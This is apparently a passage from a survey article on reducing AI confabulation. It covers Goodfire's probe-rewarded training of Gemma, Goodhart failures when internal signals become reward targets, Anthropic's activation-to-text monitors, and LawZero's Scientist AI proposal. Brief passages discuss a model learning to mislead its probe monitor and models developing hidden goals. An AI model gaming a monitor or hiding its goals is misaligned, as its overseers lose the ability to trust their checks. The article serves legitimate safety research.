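In training, Gemma wrote 32 repairs for each flagged claim. The third probe scored the corrections and the fourth scored the retractions, each estimating how likely the repair was to succeed. The training algorithm then adjusted Gemma's weights to make repairs with above-average scores more likely. Retracting is easier than correcting, because it takes only an admission of doubt, so the researchers multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65. They also adjusted a penalty to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

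The probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text, so the model in training could raise its score only by changing what it wrote. If the probes had read the model in training instead, it could have earned rewards by shifting its activations without writing anything better.

### Where the 58% comes from

Goodfire reports that the full system reduced false claims by 58% on 999 new questions. The untrained Gemma averaged 17.5 false claims per answer, as judged by Gemini, and the full system left 7.4 unresolved. The table gives each reduction as a percentage of the original 17.5, calculated from the published counts.

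| Source of the reduction | Untrained Gemma with the monitor | Trained Gemma, one repair per claim | Trained Gemma, best of 32 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false claims when Gemma writes alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fewer false claims after repairs enter the text | 26 | 35 | 35 |
| Claims repaired, minus true claims damaged | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 31 | 57 | 58 |

The middle row is the largest in every column. Once an answer contains a correction, the text after it has fewer errors. Goodfire suggests that an early correction stops Gemma from building on a mistake, and that seeing corrections may also make it more careful. The untrained model gets most of this benefit, although it repairs only about a fifth of the false claims that the monitor catches. Interrupting the answer therefore seems to matter more than how well the model corrects the claim. A control that challenged claims at random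 would show how much of the effect depends on the monitor's accuracy.

Anyone who ran the trained model without the monitor would get only the 10% reduction in the top row. That figure is still the best evidence here about the model itself, because it compares models that made a nearly equal number of claims. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, while false claims fell from 17.5 to 15.8. Training rewarded repairs written in a separate prompt, so the improvement carried over to Gemma's ordinary writing.

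With repairs in the text, the model made about 59 claims per answer, so part of the 58% drop comes from making fewer claims. As a share of all claims, unresolved false claims fell by about 55%.

### What the monitor misses and damages

With repairs in the text, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false (a precision of 0.85), and it caught 56% of the false claims (a recall of 0.56). Of the false claims it caught, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

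With best-of-32 selection, the trained model also never kept a true claim that the monitor had wrongly flagged, and without it, the model kept only a handful. The untrained model had kept about 38% of them. The reward scheme rewarded correcting and retracting claims but not keeping them, so Gemma learned to treat every flag as right. This damages about one true claim per answer, which is already subtracted in the bottom row of the table.

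Repairs can introduce new falsehoods. In one randomly chosen example, Gemma had invented facts about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a landmark US Supreme Court case on taxation, and its retraction suggested that the case didn't exist. In about 3% of answers, a wrong repair like this disrupted the rest of the text, with Gemma discussing a case while repeatedly denying any knowledge of it.

The "corrected" category also includes some modest improvements. In one case, Gemma had illustrated severe blood loss with an invented motorway collision, including an exit number and a date. It replaced the collision with a general statement about internal bleeding and dehydration, which Gemini graded as fixed. The new statement is true, but Gemma had no fact to recover because the collision never happened.

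Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so the probes may have learned to reproduce its mistakes. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this risk but can't rule out small, systematic errors.

### Side effects and cost

Training did little harm to the model's other abilities. The trained Gemma scored within one percentage point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks, and on the tenth, MMLU, its score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. When Gemini compared the two models' answers with no repairs applied, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

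Using the probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost $344,000, so Goodfire puts the saving at about ninetyfold per repair. That figure leaves out the cost of the searches that produced the probes' labels. At the same price per search, labelling the claims and grading the example repairs would cost very roughly $58,000, so the saving on a single training run is closer to sixfold. The probes can also monitor the finished model, which would be expensive with web searches.

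### New concepts or better use of old ones

Steerling-8B's developers built named concepts into the model during training, whereas Goodfire's method assumes that the model already represents what it needs but fails to use it.

One experiment supports this assumption. The researchers had the untrained Gemma write up to 256 repairs for each flagged claim and compared ways of choosing among them. A single attempt properly corrected or retracted 17% of the false claims. Using the probes to choose among 256 attempts raised this to 34%, while having Gemma choose by grading its own attempts from 1 to 10 raised it only to 22%. Gemma's activations therefore contained information that helped to identify good repairs, most of which was missing from its written grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on such grades had made the model confabulate more.

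The same data suggest that training taught the model few new facts. The untrained model fully corrected 4% of caught falsehoods on its first attempt and 14% when the probes picked the best of 256 attempts. The trained model fully corrected about 17% in one attempt. Most of the right answers were probably already among the untrained model's possible outputs, and training made it more likely to produce them.

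But the comparison somewhat favors the probes over Gemma's own grades, because the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma was not. A probe might learn from those labels that exact dates in obscure biographies are usually wrong, without detecting any doubt specific to Gemma. Training the same probes on another model's activations for the same text would help test this. If they worked equally well, they would be relying more on the text than on what Gemma knows.

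Goodfire offers several reasons why a model might fail to use such information. The model may not be confident that the task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. Or the parts of the network that check facts may be poorly connected to the parts that produce them. These problems differ from the cow classifier's, which was a missing concept.

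Training Gemma to copy the example repairs worked less well than using rewards. The system with the monitor made 39% fewer false claims, but Gemma's unaided answers contained as many as before. The researchers evaluated only one such run.

For arbitrary facts, the method can produce the right response, an admission of ignorance. In another randomly chosen example, Gemma invented names and jobs for a YouTube star's parents, then retracted the claim and wrote that it had no information about their names.

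### Teaching a model the meaning of "hallucination"

Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, tried to reduce confabulation by teaching a model the concept of hallucination. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then adjusted only the list of numbers that represents this token in Llama 3.1 8B, until the model predicted the paragraphs as well as possible. They could then use the token in instructions like any other word.

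They tested it on 1,000 factual questions that often require combining two facts, without giving the model any source to consult:

| Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Do not generate the learned token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Do not generate "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
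| Generate the learned token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |

The token was clearly related to wrong answers, since asking for it made them more common and forbidding it made them rarer. But forbidding it removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. Choosing the extra refusals at random would have left about 18.4% right and 21.1% wrong, slightly better than the actual result. Using the ordinary word "hallucinations" instead of the learned token led to fewer wrong answers, also by making the model decline more often.

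Sastre and Rosá conclude that an explicit notion of hallucination isn't enough for a model to decline only the questions it would get wrong. The definition of a confabulation contains no information about whether a particular answer is one. Goodfire's probes had millions of labelled cases from which to learn which answers were confabulations.

### When the signal becomes the target

A signal that predicts success may stop predicting it once a system optimises for that signal, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports an example from robotics. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a robot-control network, and a small pilot linked some of these features to success. Then, without further training, they had the simulated robot choose the candidate movements that most activated those features.

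The features became much more active, but the robot did worse. From four starting positions, the unmodified network succeeded every time, while the version guided by the features succeeded once, no better than when it chose at random. Four trials are too few to measure the size of the effect, but they show that strengthening a signal that accompanies success doesn't necessarily cause success.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model with half a billion weights on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward.

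After 360 training steps, Goodfire's reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which suggests that the model had not learned to disguise its errors from them. The frozen copy probably helped, as did the checks that each repair was readable and on topic. Goodfire's researchers acknowledge that further training might change this, since a model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

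Developers also want to use internal signals to monitor models that they haven't trained against those signals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that turns activations into text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The two learn together, with a reward for accurate rebuilding. The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, though they became more informative during training.

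In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning is a less complete record of what they compute. Anthropic now bases monitors it runs in production on tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

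## Scientist AI: a predictor built on a causal model of the world

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a neural network that takes a statement and outputs the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" is 0.05. The system would not start by writing text, unlike the model Goodfire trained to correct or retract false claims after writing them.

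LawZero is mainly concerned that AI systems trained to imitate people and please users may acquire hidden goals. Confabulation is a lesser concern, but the same changes in training should affect both. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Scientist AI design in definitions, proofs and informal arguments, without experiments.

### Separating facts from acts of communication

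The first step is to rewrite the training data, using a program that sorts every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results count as factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated on its website in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record that the society said this is true even though the claim is false.

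The second step adds a latent variable for the truth of each claim. When the data contain "A wrote X", the system must consider "X is true" as one possible cause of A's writing it, along with others, such as A's wish to persuade somebody. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that this forces the model to estimate whether the claim is true as well as whether somebody made it.

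In the third step, the network learns to estimate the probability of any statement y in a context x, given all n records in the data set D_n:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any data. The training loss must be zero only when the network's outputs equal P_n. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program and the loss must achieve but don't provide a finished version of either.

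### Ninety pages that repeat a falsehood

Suppose 90 web pages repeat the false saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and 10 others deny it. A network trained to imitate these pages would repeat the saying about 90% of the time, and adding more copies of it would raise that figure.

Scientist AI would have to explain why each page makes its claim. If the saying starts with even odds of being true, and an author who looks into the question gets it right 60% of the time, each independent page that repeats the saying multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each independent denial divides them by 1.5.

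If all 100 authors looked into it separately, the odds are 1.5⁸⁰, or more than 100 trillion to one in favour of the falsehood. But if the 90 pages all copied one old book, they count as a single source, and the odds fall to 1.5⁻⁹, a probability of 2.5%.

| Evidence | Imitation repeats the saying | Scientist AI's probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 90 pages for, 10 against, all independent | 90% | almost 100% |
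| 90 pages copied from one book, 10 independent denials | 90% | 2.5% |
| 100 pages copied from one book, no denials | 100% | 60% |
| The same 100 pages, and a detector that recorded two strikes on one tower | about 100% | 0% |

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat would teach such a system only about the people who make them. The first row shows that this isn't guaranteed. Rewriting the data stops the network from treating a claim as a fact, but the claim is still evidence, and 90 claims are strong evidence unless the system works out that they share a source. Identical wording and the dates in the records could help it work this out. A causal model of copying might then correct a wrong birthday that many websites had repeated, but a causal model of human births could not.

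The imitation column also represents a simpler system than any current chatbot. An ordinary language model can learn that the same sentence ends differently in an encyclopedia than in a joke book, and developers train it further to avoid popular misconceptions.

### The causal model behind the probabilities

In the paper, a causal model W is a structural causal model whose variables are statements, each either true or false. It gives every statement an equation in terms of its direct causes and noise. One model of the lightning pages has three kinds of equation:

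- The old book's claim := the truth about lightning, reversed by chance in 40% of cases.
- A copied page's claim := the book's claim.
- An independent page's claim := the truth about lightning, with the same chance of reversal.

W is a computer program that takes a statement and returns its equation, because no list could hold an equation for every possible statement. The prior gives some weight to every such program, and more to shorter ones. The data then shift the weight towards programs that explain the records well. Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one program in the collection is correct. They also assume that the same mechanisms operate in the past and the future, so a program that predicts next year's lightning has to reuse the physics that explained last year's.

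These programs define the probabilities that the network should output. The network learns to approximate those probabilities, but it need not contain any of the programs as a separate part. Fornasiere and colleagues also want to give the system a full causal model, parts of which people could inspect.

### A generator that proposes and an estimator that judges

Scientist AI has two main components. The estimator, which the paper calls the Predictor, is the network that outputs probabilities. The generator, or Explainer, generates latent statements that might help to answer a question. It can generate any statement, but only the estimator assigns each one a probability.

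The estimator can answer directly or by averaging over the generator's suggestions. If z stands for the possible truth values of those suggestions, the average is

Q(y | x) ≈ Σ_z Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where Q is the estimator's output. Suppose the generator suggests that the 90 lightning pages copied one book, and the estimator gives this a probability of 99%. The saying is then true with a probability of 0.99 × 2.5% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 3.5%. A user would see the suggestion about copying as well as the final number, and could check it.

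Fornasiere and colleagues compare the generator to an untrusted prover whose work a trusted verifier checks. The generator can therefore be inventive or even misleading without making the estimator dishonest. A good verifier can reject a bad explanation but can't add a missing one, so if the generator never suggests copying, the average leaves that explanation out. The estimator's direct answer might then differ from the average, and the difference would at least be a warning.

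### Why the answers should be calibrated

A model that imitates text has to produce a date wherever similar text would contain one. A model that instead estimates probabilities, with no relevant information about Kalai's birthday, should give each date a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. A program around it could check every date and abstain if none passed a threshold such as 75%. The proof that calibrated base models must confabulate does not apply to this setup, because it concerns models that generate text in the proportions found in their training data.

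The same network could still confabulate if asked what a person would write. Bengio explains that this question should give the same result as an ordinary language model. The user gets the estimator's own assessment only by asking whether a statement is true.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that the share of questions on which the network is overconfident shrinks to zero as training continues. Overconfident here means that the network's probability is above 95% when the ideal probability, P_n, is below 90%, or below 5% when P_n is above 10%. The result also holds for stricter margins. The proof assumes the difficult part, which is that the network's answers converge on P_n for nearly all the questions people ask. Once the two probabilities are within five percentage points of each other, neither kind of error is possible.

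Even P_n can give a high probability to a false conclusion. In the first row of the lightning table, the calculation is correct, but the conclusion is false because it relies on the wrong assumption that the pages were independent. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it depends only on the evidence and the prior, and not on what it might achieve.

### The main theorem

The paper's main theorem is about dangerous networks. Before releasing an answer, a surrounding program uses the estimator to calculate how much the release would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The estimator calculates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the program withholds the answer.

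A network counts as dangerous if using it with this guardrail would still raise the risk of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Training is partly random, so it could produce many different networks. The theorem states that

P(the trained network is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of loss, among all possible untrained networks. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous networks among those with the same loss. If at most one untrained network in a billion is dangerous at every level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common at each level, the trained network has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The proof averages this limit over the levels of loss.

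The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training can't produce a kind of network that had no chance of arising at random. The bound is useful only if both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues argue informally that they are. They limit the theorem to harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before a specified disaster could happen. If 1% of networks made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of networks that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

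They acknowledge that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors often share a cause. For example, a network that had learned to treat flattery as always harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages. No one can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly, either. Researchers could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous networks with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove that the value is right.

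The argument for a small C_bad requires that training never reward a network for the consequences of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past records, so influencing events could not improve its score. It could still predict the effects of its answers when asked.

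None of this limits how many false statements the system produces. The theorem explicitly excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which would normally include a confabulated birthday. It also excludes deliberate misuse and agents that developers build on top of the estimator.

### What researchers have tested

LawZero lists one experiment among its research papers, but it does not test Scientist AI. The researchers used Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights. While a model processed one sentence in a text, they either set some of its internal activations to zero or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. When given examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish zeroed activations from added noise. The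 result is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but the experiment did not measure calibration or false statements.

An independent experiment, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), comes closer. It tested whether seven current models, none trained as LawZero proposes, already give the same probability by both of the estimator's routes. In one type of question, a model was given the track records of several news sources and their reports on a claim. In separate prompts, it estimated the probability that the claim was true, the probability that one source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true in each of two cases, if that source was careful and if it was careless. Potash then compared the first estimate with the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the source was to be careful or careless.

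The results are in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap between the two routes | Average error of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
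| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two best models were already consistent to within about two percentage points, so training for consistency might add little to them on questions like these. Their answers were also further from the truth than from their own averages, so a model can be consistent and still wrong. Some of that error was unavoidable, because many questions described probabilities only in words such as "usually".

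Inconsistency was still a useful warning, since larger gaps tended to go with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But averaging over latent variables didn't reliably correct those errors. Where Gemini's two answers differed widely, the averaged answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller error. A model trained on LawZero's objective might do better, since it would learn to make both routes match P_n.

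LawZero has not yet tested its own system. Bengio and colleagues intend to train the estimator from scratch, but suggest that adapting an existing language model with rewritten data and the new objective could provide early evidence. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

### Learning causes without acting

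Critics object that a system which only observes can't learn causes. The survey of the 100 plots, for example, could not show whether grass attracts cows or farmers bring them there. Scientist AI would not run an experiment, such as laying turf, to find out. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, when two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over them and has no drive to determine which is correct.

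With equal weight on the two theories, the system would give a randomly chosen plot a 70% chance of having a cow once every plot has turf. That is a reasonable bet on one plot, but the true share of plots with a cow will be either 90% or 50%. If asked whether more than 70 plots would have a cow, the system should answer "50%". This answer shows that it doesn't know the cause, which is better than confidently asserting the wrong one. The weights also depend on the prior when the data fit both theories equally well, so a prior that favours short programs could give one theory more weight without any evidence for it.

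LawZero's best reply is that a fixed data set can contain other people's interventions. The scientific record already includes medical trials and laboratory experiments, and one farmer's trial with turf would settle the question about cows. The paper also rules out causal models in which an effect comes before its cause. People's statements about causes are further evidence, although the system would treat most of them as claims.

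New questions will still need new experiments. Bengio describes the system as a theoretical scientist whose predictions could later help others plan experiments. The surrounding program could also search databases or run simulations, and developers could add experimental results to the data for the next training run. This would be slower than letting a model learn continuously from its own actions, as some competing systems might. But training the estimator that way would reward it for its effects on the world, which would break the rule that the safety argument depends on.

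### Whether "X is true" would mean that X is true

In most areas, the training data contain many claims and few facts that the rewriting program can confirm. The variable called "X is true" could therefore come to represent something else that explains the claims equally well, such as "experts would say X". The name doesn't prevent this, because the loss doesn't compare the variable directly with the world when nobody has observed the fact. This is the identifiability problem again, although here the latent variables have names from the start.

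LawZero proposes expressing the latent variables in ordinary language. The same words then appear in confirmed facts, in people's claims and in the latent variables, so the network has to learn a meaning that fits all three uses. "The drug lowers blood pressure" must agree with its translations and paraphrases, contradict "The drug has no effect on blood pressure", and help to explain both measurements from patients and articles by doctors. Bengio and colleagues expect that a variable with some other meaning would explain this evidence less compactly, and that training would therefore select against it.

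These constraints would eliminate many wrong meanings, but "experts would say X" satisfies most of them. Experts accept translations of statements they agree with and reject contradictions, and their opinions explain what they write more directly than the truth does. The constraints can distinguish "experts would say X" from "X is true" only where experts are wrong and a measurement shows it. Such cases may be rare in the training data, but they are where a user would most want to know the difference.

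The rewriting program could also wrongly label a claim as fact, and the estimator would then learn to treat an error as certain. LawZero's examples of factual statements include "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer," so the program would sometimes have to determine whether the evidence for a causal claim is strong enough to call it a fact.

When an audience member asked which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of a latent variable might drift, and that he couldn't completely rule this out. The paper proposes testing for drift with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what somebody claimed. A harder test would use claims that most experts accepted until measurements refuted them, and would leave those measurements out of the training data. If the remaining evidence still shows that a claim is false, a system that had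 learned the variable's intended meaning should give the claim a low probability but still predict that experts would have asserted it.
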